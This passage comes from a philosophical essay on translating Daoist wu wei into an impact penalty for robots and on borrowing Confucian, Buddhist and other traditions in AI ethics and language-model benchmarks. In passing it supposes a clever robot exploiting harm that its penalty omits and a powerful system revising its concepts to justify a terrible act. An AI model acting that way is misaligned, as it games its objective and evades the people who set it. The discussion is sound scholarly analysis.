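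The penalty covers the first part fairly well and leaves out the second. Alan Chan makes the second part central in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Laozi, the legendary author of the *Daodejing*. Chan contrasts wu wei with any action driven by self-serving desire. Someone who lived by wu wei would not start a war of aggression, though the *Daodejing* does not rule out fighting altogether. Chan also thinks it makes no sense to speak of a wu wei way of stealing, because the desire to steal would never arise. A pickpocket who takes one coin from a millionaire closes off almost no options, so the penalty for the theft would be close to zero.

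The difference is greater still in Slingerland (2000). *Effortless Action* holds that wu wei describes the state of mind of the person acting, not what that person does or leaves undone. In this state, actions flow from spontaneous inclinations without inner struggle, yet fit the situation perfectly. Slingerland finds the ideal among early Confucians as well as Daoists, although the term occurs only once in the *Analects*. On this reading, a surgeon might be busy all day and still act by wu wei, and an anxious surgeon would not achieve it just by being idle.

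Many scholars have studied wu wei mainly as a way of governing, which brings it closer to a rule about interference. Slingerland thinks that the political ideal depends on the personal one, and that wu wei makes sense only within a belief in a cosmic order that people can join. Han Feizi, a later thinker who rejected that belief, reduced wu wei to an administrative technique. An impact penalty looks much like another such technique, not necessarily a bad one, but one that draws little on what made wu wei an ideal.

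Under the formula, the robot also trades reward for less interference, giving up two points to spare five uses of the lawn. This trade-off is hard to find in the *Daodejing*, where interference is supposed to spoil the result. In chapter 37 the dao never acts and yet leaves nothing undone, and in chapter 57 people get poorer as prohibitions multiply. If interference always spoiled the result, a robot that knew all the consequences would need no penalty, because the less intrusive plan would already earn more. The penalty is more useful to a robot whose estimates of reward leave out some of the damage, as any real robot's estimates do.

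### Trying not to try

A person in wu wei still makes choices and may stop to think about what lies ahead. But Slingerland says that such a person responds to a situation as directly as a nose responds to a bad smell, without relying on abstract reflection or calculation. The park robot reaches its plan by calculation, comparing 7 with 7.5, even if the plan is gentle.

A designer could move the calculation into training, as affinity-based training does by applying its penalty while the agent learns. Afterwards the agent may simply respond to each situation as its training has disposed it to, without working out a score. This is closer to Slingerland's account, since he treats wu wei as a lasting transformation of character. But responding without deliberation isn't enough for wu wei. A thermostat does that too, and nobody would credit it with the harmony of body, emotions and mind that Slingerland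 describes.

People who have not yet achieved wu wei have to work towards it, but the effort seems to spoil the result. For example, a host who tries hard to seem relaxed makes the guests nervous. Slingerland calls this the paradox of wu wei. The philosopher David Nivison had found the same structure in early Confucian thought about virtue, which people can acquire only if they don't consciously try to. Slingerland reads much of early Confucian and Daoist philosophy as a series of responses to this problem.

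Scholars disagree about whether wu wei involves a paradox. P. J. Ivanhoe sees it as a riddle instead, which suggests that it has a solution, while *The Paradox of Wuwei* (2013) argues that the paradox is real, particularly in the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*. Chad Hansen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoism*, considers Laozi's wu wei slogan both paradoxical and unnatural for humans. He thinks the *Zhuangzi* represents a more mature Daoism, which accepts language and social conventions as natural for human beings. If so, anyone looking for a Daoist principle for machines might do better to start from an idea other than wu wei.

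The paradox of trying not to try is milder for a machine, because the engineer who builds it can do the trying. It returns if the robot itself keeps searching for the highest score, for example by surveying the lawn all night for a plan that closes off no options. D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, translates wu wei as "not acting-for" and reads chapter 2 of the *Daodejing* as advice against fixing in advance on what is beautiful or good. A robot that fixes on the least possible interference is therefore still acting for a goal.

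### An obligation not to force things

Deontic logic has more trouble with wu wei than reinforcement learning does. Let w mean that agent i acts by wu wei. In STIT logic, a duty to act this way would be

O[i]w.

If wu wei excludes imposed purposes, an agent that adopts it in order to do its duty has already failed. If no agent can secure the state by trying, a duty to attain it also violates the principle that "ought" implies "can". Just as a hospital can require a surgeon to be in bed by ten but can't sensibly require her to fall asleep, a Daoist could have a duty to practise without a duty to reach the state that practice may lead to.

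Alan Chan has a textual reason for the same conclusion. Wu wei, as Chan reads it, does not stipulate what people ought to do. A sage drinks little because the sage has no great desire to drink, whereas a rule to drink less would call for purposeful striving. (An early religious commentary, the *Xiang'er*, did find moral precepts in the *Daodejing*, so at least some Daoists wanted rules.)

More broadly, Hansen contrasts the Western conception of norms as laws, which oblige and forbid, with the Daoist conception of them as paths, which permit and invite. The permission operator of standard deontic logic can't express the Daoist conception on its own, because Pp means only that p is not forbidden. If there are no prohibitions, every possible act is permitted, so telling the park robot that it may dig a ditch and may also pave the lawn gives it no information. The Mīmāṃsā permission operator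 doesn't help either, because it always marks an exception to an earlier ban.

To represent an invitation, a formalism has to express that some permitted acts suit the situation better than others. A score can do this because it ranks the robot's plans without making any of them a duty. This is a point in favour of the sketch.

### Names and uncounted options

The *Daodejing* opens with the statement that a way that can be spoken of is not the constant way. Most traditional Chinese commentators took this to mean that words cannot capture the dao, and Alan Chan finds good reason for this reading, since names set boundaries and the dao has none. In chapter 25, the speaker doesn't know its name and uses "dao" as a makeshift name.

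This is a weak objection to the formula, because the formula does not describe the dao. A model of a lawn can help a robot choose a drain even if the dao, as the source of all things, cannot be described.

The book's next line is a bigger problem because it makes the same point about names in general, and c depends on names. Before the robot can count options, somebody has to decide where one option ends and the next begins. Suppose the six uses that plan A rules out are football, cricket, rounders, picnics, sunbathing and open-air concerts. A designer who listed them as "ball games" and "sitting on the grass" would count only two. Plan A would then score 9 and beat the ditch, although the concrete covers the same grass.

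Other options are missing from the list because nobody has thought of them. In the *Zhuangzi*, the philosopher Huizi smashes some enormous gourds because they are too big to use as containers or ladles. Zhuangzi tells him that he could have floated down a river in one. A robot that listed only containers and ladles as uses would assign zero penalty to smashing the gourds. D'Ambrosio pairs this story with another, about a family that makes a balm for chapped hands and uses it while bleaching silk. A stranger who sees a use the family had missed buys the recipe, supplies the balm to an army that wins its battle, and receives land and a title.

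Requiring actions to be reversible works better here than the count, because the robot doesn't have to know what a gourd is good for to know that nobody can put a smashed one back together. But no action is reversible in every detail, since even a refilled ditch will have different grass growing on it. The designer still has to specify which differences matter, though this is easier than listing every possible use of a gourd.

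Hansen's interpretation suggests a way to live with the difficulty. Chapter 12 of the *Daodejing* criticises the conventional five colours. Hansen thinks the *Zhuangzi* improves on this criticism by looking for more flexible schemes instead of giving up colour words, so that eight or twelve colours would be better than five. A robot could treat its list of options in the same way, extending it whenever a visitor does something unexpected on the lawn, though this would not prevent any damage the robot had already done.

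### Whose options count

A ditch that hardly bothers walkers may drain a pool where frogs breed. According to Hansen, Confucians and Mohists, unlike Daoists, mostly limited moral concern to human beings. So a Daoist could ask why c should leave out the frogs, and then why one walker's picnic should count as much as a whole season's frogs.

The sage in the *Zhuangzi* holds to no fixed scheme of right and wrong, so the book gives little hope of a final answer. It begins with a gigantic bird that flies so high that a small bird laughs at it. D'Ambrosio points out that the gigantic bird sees little except blue from that height and misses details a small bird would notice, though readers often side with it because it has the wider view. A designer with a complete map of the park might overlook the frogs in the same way.

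D'Ambrosio advises lodging in a perspective for a while without holding on to it too tightly. A robot could do something like this with several lists and several weights. If the same plan came out best on all of them, the robot would carry it out, and otherwise it would ask somebody. Two people who agreed on the list could disagree greatly about the weight and still both favour the ditch. This method still requires judgments of right and wrong, since someone has to choose which lists to include. But a sceptic who rejected every choice of list would have no grounds for leaving the path flooded either.

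### Morality as a sign of decline

In chapter 18 of the *Daodejing*, humaneness and duty appear after people have abandoned the great dao, filial piety appears when families are in conflict, and loyal ministers appear when the state is in confusion. On this view, explicit morality is a sign that something has already gone wrong. Alan Chan also finds a stronger claim in the book, that deliberate moral effort deepens the loss of natural goodness. Chapter 38 expresses the contrast between natural and deliberate goodness as a paradox, in which the highest virtue is not virtuous and therefore has virtue.

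A written penalty for interference would be explicit morality of this kind. If Daoists are right about people, the penalty might make matters worse by training a robot to keep its score up regardless of what happens to the park.

The argument depends, however, on there being a natural goodness to lose. People in the *Daodejing* have de, a power or virtue that they receive from the dao and can return to, but a robot has only what its makers gave it. If they delete the penalty, the reward for a dry path remains and the robot lays the concrete. Daoism's hope of a return to original nature therefore doesn't extend to machines, because nobody can improve a machine by removing its rules and waiting for such a nature to emerge.

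The *Daodejing* also allows some second-best measures. Chapter 3 advises rulers not to prize rare goods, so that people are not tempted to steal them. Chan accepts that a government might adopt such policies as a guide towards the ideal, but notes that a true sage would never have prized the goods. An impact penalty could likewise be a second-best measure, a precaution for agents that are not sages.

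### Prediction and control

D'Ambrosio doubts that such precautions can solve the problem, because they belong to the way of thinking that produced it. In one of his examples, the economist Joshua Gans gave his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She worked out that the more water her brother drank, the more sweets she would earn. The writer Brian Christian suggests taking away an equal amount whenever she gives him too much water, so that she gains nothing. D'Ambrosio describes this as repairing one mechanism with another. Subtracting λc from a reward is the same kind of repair, and a clever robot would look for harm that c doesn't include.

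D'Ambrosio mainly criticises the belief that with enough data we can know, predict and control the world. AI systems find correlations in records of what people have done, and acting on their predictions helps to make them true. A film service offers you a film because it predicts that you will choose it if offered. When software sends the police to an area with many recorded crimes, they find more crime there, and the software uses those records in its next prediction. Daoist texts also recommend going along with patterns, but in his reading they treat those patterns as loose guides to a world mostly beyond our knowledge and control.

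This criticism applies to the penalty, because the robot has to predict what each plan will close off. Suppose that the ditch has a 5% chance of draining the frogs' pool, and that draining it would close off 20 more options. The expected value of c rises from one to two, and plan B's score falls to 7, level with plan A's. If the robot overestimates the chance at 7%, plan B's score drops to 6.8 and the robot lays the concrete. A small error in the estimate is enough to change the robot's choice, in this case to the more forceful plan.

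D'Ambrosio goes too far in saying that AI leaves little, if any, room for ambiguity. A robot that assigns the pool a 5% chance of draining is not certain about it, and a language model can set out several readings of the same poem. His own practical suggestion relies on this ability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. D'Ambrosio would like these machines to remain uncertain, and to enhance people's preferences instead of maximising their satisfaction. Engineers could build lasting uncertainty into a model, but the proposal to enhance preferences needs a clearer account of how enhancing differs from maximising.

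D'Ambrosio puts more weight on people's attitudes than on design. In the *Zhuangzi*, an old gardener carries water to his plants by hand. A disciple of Confucius recommends a simple lever, and the gardener refuses because a machine would make his heart mechanical. D'Ambrosio thinks the gardener is worried about coming to think only in terms of yield, not rejecting technology. Applied to AI, the story suggests that before tuning a park robot's weights, we should ask whether the park needs a robot at all, which we can't settle by adjusting λ.

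### Daoism in design and education

Two papers from 2026 use wu wei to rethink how people use technology, but neither turns wu wei into a rule for machines. Zhu, Mah and Cho interviewed 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners about how they reflect in everyday life, and identified three elements of reflection: stillness, in which people let go of roles and fixed distinctions; resonance, an open attention to oneself and the situation; and emergence, in which new understanding comes from adapting to the rhythms of the body and of nature. They argue that reflection apps focus too much on reviewing data and solving problems.

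One priest described his phone mostly as a distraction, with nonsense calls all day. A phone call closes off hardly any options, so the park robot's formula would miss this kind of interference. For a phone, a designer could sensibly count interruptions instead, but even a silent phone doesn't produce stillness, which the participants said they practise through meditation or full attention to a single task. The interviews are good evidence of what committed Daoists value, but they didn't test any device.

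Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, contrasts wu wei with youwei (deliberate and forced action) in schools and universities. Xie counts several harms of AI in education as youwei, including synthetic misinformation, the loss of critical thinking when students rely on a machine to think for them, and the environmental damage from computing. In Xie's view, AI may support a student's self-cultivation but must not replace it.

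The label "forced" does not identify these harms very well. For a student with an essay due tomorrow, letting a chatbot write it is the effortless option. Xie can object to this only by reading Daoist self-cultivation as long personal effort without shortcuts. That reading is plausible, but it means that an educational tool should sometimes make things harder, and a penalty on interference does not specify when.

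Xie also compares the opacity of AI systems with the dao, and recommends revering what we cannot fully know rather than forcing everything to be transparent. This comparison seems mistaken, because a marking system that gives some pupils lower grades for no visible reason may have a fault, and its makers ought to look for it.

### A dao that a machine could learn

Hansen would reject the comparison for a different reason, since he denies that the dao is mystical or unteachable. In his account, living things notice, choose and walk one of the possible paths that make up the dao, and they get better with practice. They gain know-how, like a musician's, which people can pass on through language as well as by example. Hansen compares the natural dao to a satellite navigator that offers several routes. He reads the book's opening line as a remark about change, meaning that no way is constant because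 people can guide and revise the ways that guide them.

This makes the sketch look more Daoist. An agent that learns by trial and error gains know-how through practice, and c is the number of paths no longer open to others. A robot that kept c low would leave other creatures room to find their own way, which Hansen's Daoists would value.

The score still doesn't fully match Hansen's reading, in which every step closes some paths and opens others. The concrete drain might make seven new things possible, such as cycling to school in winter. If the robot subtracted these from the six the drain closes off, c would be −1 and plan A would score 10.5. But a robot that earned points for opening paths would have a reason to keep building. The designer has to choose between a rule that ignores new possibilities and one that rewards interference, and Hansen's reading does not settle which is better.

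Hansen's interpretation is also only one of several. Hall and Ames (1998), in *Daoist philosophy*, describe Daoist sensibilities as expressed through anecdote and metaphor in fields as different as military strategy and poetry. Such material supports many readings. A modeller who prefers the ineffable dao of the traditional commentators cannot use Hansen's reply, but modellers who accept either interpretation can still answer that the formula was never meant to describe the dao.

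As with Liu's functional morality, the objection about the agent's state of mind defeats the ambitious aim of building a robot that has achieved wu wei, but not the modest aim of building one that leaves parks usable. Ghasemi and Crowley warn that such notions are not universal primitives, and claim only to be inspired by Daoism. The problem of the gourd affects both aims, because however cautious a robot is about the options on its list, it can still destroy something whose use nobody has thought of yet.

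## Drawing on several traditions without merging them

The proposal to reward robots for low-impact actions takes an idea from Daoism without claiming to formalise Daoism. Other writers borrow ideas from several traditions at once, without claiming to represent any of them faithfully or to have united them. A synthesis would unite the traditions in a single ethical theory that gives one verdict where they disagree.

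Borrowing avoids the usual form of the incompatibility objection, because a formula can't misrepresent Confucianism if nobody claims it represents Confucianism. But the borrowed idea loses the authority of its tradition, so the borrower has to show that it is useful in its new setting.

### Four ways of borrowing

The most developed example is philosopher Shannon Vallor's 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*, which draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe the character traits people need to live well with new technologies. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Vallor finds seven elements of moral self-cultivation in all three traditions, including habit, self-examination, attention to what matters morally and the extension of moral concern to more people. Vallor adds a list of twelve virtues, such as honesty, humility, care and flexibility.

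In a reply to critics, also called *Technology and the Virtues* (2017), Vallor explains that the comparisons rest on "conceptual resonances", ideas close enough for people from different traditions to discuss, though not equivalent. Vallor expects some conflicts between the traditions to remain irreconcilable. The virtues are meant for the people who design, use and regulate machines, so they do not give engineers a rule to program.

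The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also sets technical standards, gave a similar task to a committee. The committee's *Classical Ethics in A/IS* (autonomous and intelligent systems) has sections on Buddhism, Ubuntu and Japanese Shinto, and mentions Confucianism without giving it a section. Ubuntu is a sub-Saharan tradition which holds that a person is a person through other people, and in Shinto, artefacts have spirits, as rivers and trees do. The committee recommends adding the Buddhist idea of "proper relationships" to Western methods. Drawing on Ubuntu, the committee asks how a system affects its community. It also asks designers to work closely with the people concerned. These are the members' opinions, not IEEE's position, but the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* includes a chapter with the same title.

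Zhu and colleagues compare Western and Confucian role ethics using the philosopher Charles Ess's method of pros hen (Greek for "towards one") pluralism. On this view, traditions can interpret an idea in irreducibly different ways and still be connected, because they all refer to that idea. Here, the shared idea is that a role both describes a relationship and prescribes conduct. For example, a father who brings his child to an emergency department knows what to expect of the doctor on duty, even if he knows nothing else about them.

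The traditions differ over how jobs relate to families. The philosopher Tim Dare thinks a profession may permit its members to do some things that ordinary morality forbids. Confucians model public roles on family ones, and doubt that an unfilial child would make a loyal employee. For designers, this raises the question, which Zhu and colleagues leave open, of whether a robot could apply what it learns as a family companion to work as a nurse.

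In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley borrow ren, wu wei and several ideas from Persian ethics as research questions. They also sketch an architecture in which a filter blocks forbidden actions and a "context router" then chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one. This is the closest of the four to something an engineer could build, though they report no experiments. The parts correspond to the three standard Western theories, and neither ren nor wu wei has a part of its own.

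| | What it borrows | What it claims | What a designer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallor | Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ideas about self-cultivation | Resonance without equivalence | A vocabulary for judging technologies and the conduct of their makers |
| IEEE | Buddhist relationships, Ubuntu community, Shinto views of artefacts | Additions to Western methods | Advice on consultation and further study |
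| Zhu and colleagues | Western and Confucian ideas about roles | A common reference point with irreducible differences | Questions to settle before giving a robot a role |
| Ghasemi and Crowley | Ren, wu wei and Persian ideas | Inspiration, not universal concepts | Research questions and an untested architecture |

### Is the borrowing ornamental?

*Finding a place for buddhism in the ethics of the future* (2018), by the Buddhism scholar Emily McRae, welcomes Vallor's use of Asian traditions but asks whether Buddhism was only decorative in a project that was really Aristotelian. Vallor replies that the comparison has a practical purpose and that a historical study would have to meet a higher standard. Including Buddhism also corrects the impression that virtue ethics is a Greek invention. And the traditions correct one another, since Aristotle took little interest in family life, which Confucians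 discuss at length, and paid little attention to suffering, which is central to Buddhism.

The last of these answers is the most convincing. A way to test a borrowing is to remove the tradition and see whether the result changes. Most of the seven elements would remain if any one tradition were removed, because Vallor finds them in all three. The extension of moral concern is a partial exception. Vallor admits that its role in Aristotle is obscure, while Confucians and Buddhists discuss it openly, so a purely Aristotelian book might have omitted it. But Confucianism could have supplied it without Buddhism. Buddhism mainly adds attention to suffering, including that of animals, which is enough to make its contribution substantive.

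Ghasemi and Crowley are easier to accuse of selective reading. They give each tradition about a sentence, and they list the maqasid, the purposes of Islamic law, among Persian ideas, although jurists across the Muslim world developed them. Their best defence is that they only raise questions, and even a superficial reading can prompt a useful question. Selective reading does more harm when someone uses a tradition's name to win trust for a product. People who borrow from a tradition can avoid this by saying what they have left out and why, as Vallor does when she says that each of the classical views includes some commitments that are "simply wrong".

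### Ideas without their practices

A borrowed idea may depend on beliefs or practices that the borrower leaves behind. McRae's example was the cultivation of character. If Buddhists deny a lasting self, it is unclear what they would be cultivating. Vallor answers that Buddhists accept the appearance of a fairly stable person with memories and habits, and that practical ethics needs no more than this. A Buddhist can even work on this apparent personality to become less attached to it. This reply works for the same reason that conventional truth can make sense of Mina's debt for the mango.

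The objection is harder to answer when a practice controls how people use an idea. In one Buddhist story, the Buddha in a former life gives away his wife and children to wandering priests. Vallor says such stories stretch people's sense of what generosity could be, and that each listener then finds a more modest path rather than copying them. A machine that learned from exemplars as Govindarajulu and colleagues describe might generalise from this story that it should hand over dependants on request. Vallor's book avoids the difficulty because its readers are people, who can take up a practice along with the idea.

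The IEEE committee changes Buddhist ethics more than Vallor does. It says that Buddhist ethics is concerned exclusively with liberation, then offers a secular version whose goal is to reduce suffering. It compares this version with Epicurean philosophy and with theories that aim to reduce harm. Reducing suffering may still be a good goal, but calling it Buddhist doesn't add much, because a designer who wants only the secular version could have taken it from Epicurus.

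### Whose categories decide

Western categories can determine what people borrow from other traditions, even when they want to escape those categories. The IEEE committee criticises the "monopoly" of Western ethics, but it credits Western philosophers with scientific methods and puts Buddhism "in the camp of mores", meaning customs that people accept without examining them. It argues that Buddhists assume liberation is good without asking why. Aristotle also started from a shared assumption, that everyone calls the highest good happiness, but his ethics isn't usually classed as mere custom for that reason.

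The same assumption affects the committee's technical advice. The committee says that theories of duty and theories that judge actions by their consequences suit programming best, because they are abstract enough to apply to non-human agents. Yet it also calls Buddhist ethics "clearly goal-oriented", which should make it a candidate too. The Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto sections instead lead to recommendations about dialogue and research.

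Vallor's categories are also selective, though less obviously. Vallor chose three traditions for their especially strong similarities on moral self-cultivation, a standard that favours traditions resembling virtue ethics. It would count against the *Daodejing*, which treats deliberate moral effort as part of the problem.

Vallor replies that a European training limits one's understanding of Buddhism but is also where the conversation has to start. This is a fair answer if borrowers can change their categories along the way, and Vallor does so in one case. In Aristotelian and Confucian ethics, learners can all look to the same kind of model person. McRae pointed out that in Buddhism the best action depends on what is psychologically possible for someone at that moment. Vallor accepts this and suggests that it may be a better account of moral examples than the Aristotelian and Confucian ones.

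### The case for pluralism in AI alignment

In a 2020 talk on AI alignment, Zhi-Xuan gave four reasons for philosophical pluralism. Zhi-Xuan used the term to mean working seriously with several traditions and being open to the possibility that the alignment problem has more than one good answer.

1. Researchers who study only familiar philosophy are like someone who looks for lost keys only under a streetlight.
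2. Nobody is certain which moral view is right, so it is sensible to spread the effort across several.
3. People with different moral views are unlikely to support AI that ignores theirs.
4. Respect for people as equals includes letting them choose their own ideals.

Zhi-Xuan finds the last reason the most compelling, but the reasons support different kinds of work. A search for new ideas can succeed by borrowing one useful idea, even loosely. Political support requires more faithful borrowing, because Confucians have little reason to trust a machine for following a version of ren that they don't recognise. Respect for people's choices requires asking them, since someone raised among Confucian ideas may reject those ideas. Zhi-Xuan, for example, grew up finding much of Confucian thought pointless and oppressive.

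One example in the talk was an agent whose goals depend on how it represents the world. If the agent learns better physics and its old concepts disappear, it is unclear what its goals refer to. Madhyamaka Buddhists hold that no representation is uniquely correct, but that some are better than others for relieving suffering. Zhi-Xuan suggested that an agent could likewise choose its concepts to serve certain ends. In the discussion that followed, one reader worried that a powerful system might do something terrible and then revise its concepts to justify it. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep some ends fixed while the concepts changed. Choosing those ends is the same problem as deciding what an agent trained on emptiness should hold firmly.

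The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that pluralism would matter if researchers had to define "the good" and have a machine maximise it, because a small mistake in the definition could be disastrous. But Shah thinks they can instead aim for a general method for building systems that carry out a particular task as people intended. Markets, governments and public pressure would then determine what people use the systems for, as with other technologies.

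Zhi-Xuan replied that understanding what people mean takes common sense, including moral common sense, and that assistants and care robots have very open-ended tasks. Shah answered that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics. A system that doesn't push its goals to extremes can also survive some errors.

Shah is probably right that a useful assistant doesn't need a definition of the good, since today's language models interpret most everyday requests sensibly without being given one. Sensible interpretation helps less when reasonable people disagree about what a task includes. Shah's approach leaves such disagreements to the public and its institutions, so they, rather than the assistant, need to be pluralistic.

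Another participant objected that the technical problems of AI need "bespoke" philosophy, because old texts, Western or Buddhist, are unlikely to contain solutions to problems their writers had never heard of. This seems right about the agent with changing concepts, where Madhyamaka offers an attitude but no algorithm. The objection is less convincing when the old problem and the new one have the same structure. For example, Mīmāṃsā writers worked in detail on what someone should do after deciding to break a rule, a question that also arises for robots.

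### A care robot with one free hour

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) criticises many ethical approaches to care robots for relying on a single perspective. Using several perspectives is harder when they disagree about what the robot should do.

Suppose a care robot has a free hour at noon. Its owner's father would like help with lunch and some company. A neighbour the family has never met hasn't eaten since yesterday and has a leg wound that needs cleaning. The robot can divide the hour between them.

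Let x be the father's minutes and y the neighbour's. Help does more good at first than later, so let the benefit be √x for the father and 2√y for the neighbour, who gets twice as much from the same amount of time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If w is the extra weight that the father receives, the robot maximises

w√x + 2√y, where x + y = 60.

The best split is the one at which another minute would be worth the same to either person, which gives x/y = (w/2)².

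Impartial compassion of Śāntideva's kind sets w at 1. The father gets 12 minutes and the neighbour 48. Confucian care with distinction gives the father more weight because of his relationship to the owner. At a weight of 4, the numbers are reversed. (With the 9 to 1 weights of the Confucian car, the neighbour would get about three minutes.)

Daoist restraint, by contrast, concerns how much the robot should do at all. As with the park robot, one can represent it roughly as a penalty, here 0.25 for each minute the robot spends on somebody. The Daoist texts give no weights for the two people, so this version treats them equally. It also lets the robot leave part of the hour unused.

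| | Father | Neighbour | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial compassion | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | 0 |
| Graded care | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 0 |
| Restraint with equal weights | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 40 minutes |

A synthesis would have to choose one row or find a new one. Averaging the first two rows gives each person 30 minutes, the same as setting w to 2. This is a third moral view, in which a father counts exactly twice as much as a stranger. The Buddhist still objects to the favouritism, and the Confucian thinks the father gets too little.

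Adding restraint to graded care is worse, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Without the penalty, weights of 4 and 1 give the same split as weights of 1 and 0.25, since only their ratio matters. With the penalty, the first pair still uses the whole hour, but the second uses only five minutes, four for the father and one for the neighbour. Nothing in Confucian or Daoist ethics determines which pair is right. Ghasemi and Crowley make the general point that moral theories usually have no common scale, so a combined reward depends on how one scales its parts.

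The formulas also simplify each tradition. A Confucian wouldn't apply the weights in an emergency, since Mencius expects anyone to be alarmed at seeing a child about to fall into a well. If the neighbour had collapsed, the robot should go next door at once. A Buddhist might ask why the robot considers only these two people when somebody across the city may be suffering more, and a Daoist might ask whether the neighbour wants a robot in the flat.

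Some Confucians would also ask why the owner isn't having lunch with his father. Vallor raises a similar concern about robot carers and, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, follows Mencius in holding that there are troubles "a good human being will not avoid". The formula can't express this concern because it assumes that the robot is the one to help.

### No rule for conflicts

*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the objection to constitutions, the written principles that some companies use to train language models. A constitution that requires a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what the model should do when the two conflict. The model learns some way of weighing them during training, and that weighting is hidden inside the network. A robot with Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist principles would have the same problem.

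Ghasemi and Crowley want to keep such conflicts visible by giving each value its own score instead of adding them up. One plan beats another if it scores higher on at least one value and lower on none. This method can eliminate bad plans in many settings, but it doesn't eliminate any way of dividing the robot's hour. If the scores are the father's benefit, the neighbour's benefit and the time left unused, then every minute added to one comes out of another, so no division beats any other. The method doesn't even rule out ignoring both people for the whole hour. The context router doesn't help either, because choosing one policy over the others would still require a reason.

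They also mention minimum levels for each value, which is more promising. Suppose the father's lunch takes 15 minutes, the neighbour's wound and meal take 25, and both people want the help. Followers of all three traditions could probably accept those 40 minutes, since a Confucian wouldn't ignore the neighbour and an impartial Buddhist cares about the father too. Their dispute would then be about the other 20 minutes of the hour. But if the two tasks took 70 minutes, no division would meet both minimums, and the robot would still need a priority.

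Somebody also has to decide about the 20 minutes. Leaving it to the owner respects the owner's ideals but gives the neighbour no say. A housing association could set a rule for all the robots in the building, which the neighbours would have to negotiate. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point from role ethics, saying that judgments about what is benevolent in a role rest on norms that encode a community's consensus.

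Defenders of borrowing from several traditions can reply that a single tradition doesn't guarantee a rule for conflicts either. Liu's Confucian rules left it unclear whether a robot's role comes before its duty to refuse wrongdoing, and the two conflicting values in *The Specification Trap* didn't come from different traditions. This is a good reply to anyone who expects one tradition to be free of dilemmas, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do. Vallor can leave conflicts open because people can go on discussing them, but the robot has to choose which door to go to first.

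### Tests on language models

Recent work on language models often uses several ethical theories, most of them Western. *MET* (2026), a study of "culture-aware" moral reasoning, uses a prompt with eight theories to choose from. They include utilitarianism, care ethics and an "ethical pluralism" that compares frameworks without reducing them to one rule, but none is Confucian, Buddhist or Daoist. The researchers used Google Translate to put the prompt into other languages and kept the same eight theories.

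*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgments and reasoning across languages. The judgments diverged, but the reasoning used largely the same ethical frameworks. The clearest exception was Hindi, where theories of duty were the most common framework, with a share of 0.38. The similarity may partly come from the labels. A Confucian argument about a parent involves both duty and care, but it has to count as one or the other if the labels force a choice between them.

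*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates what a model judges to be right, what it predicts people will do and what it decides itself. This distinction matters when borrowing from a tradition, because a model might predict that most people would put a father first without judging that they should. The researchers warn against training models to give a single answer to such dilemmas, and acknowledge that their English prompts and dictionary of moral terms impose a mostly Western framing.

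Religion provides a more direct test of whether models treat traditions fairly. *FaithfulBench* (2026) examines whether a model's advice upholds the faith that a user professes, across several traditions. It cites two earlier findings by a consortium that studies faith and ethics in AI. When ethical questions touched on religion, models mentioned it less often than American adults expected, and their advice about joining and leaving a tradition differed systematically between traditions. The second finding is more worrying for Zhi-Xuan's argument from respect, because a model that makes one faith easier to leave than another isn't treating users' choices equally, whereas leaving religion out of an answer may be caution.

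None of these studies tests whether a model can keep borrowed traditions apart. A researcher could adapt the design of *OMIT the Action* (2026), which instructs a model to reason strictly as a Kantian, an Aristotelian or a care ethicist, without taking its main reasons from rival theories. The researcher could write Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist versions of the instructions and ask the model to divide the care robot's hour under each. If all three produced the same division, the model would be using the traditions' vocabulary without their priorities.

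Other projects give a model material from a tradition and leave the model to weigh it. *ArGen* (2025) discusses Varshney's proposal to use viśeṣa-dharma, the context-specific duties of Hindu philosophy, in alignment. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents CPW-Drive, in which a language model makes driving decisions using Chinese philosophical principles and historical cases that fit the situation. The principles are written in ordinary language, and the designers chose not to turn Confucian values into numerical rewards. This removes the problem of units, since nobody has to assign a number to a father or a stranger. But the model still has to favour somebody when the principles conflict, and its designers can discover its priorities only by testing it on many such cases.
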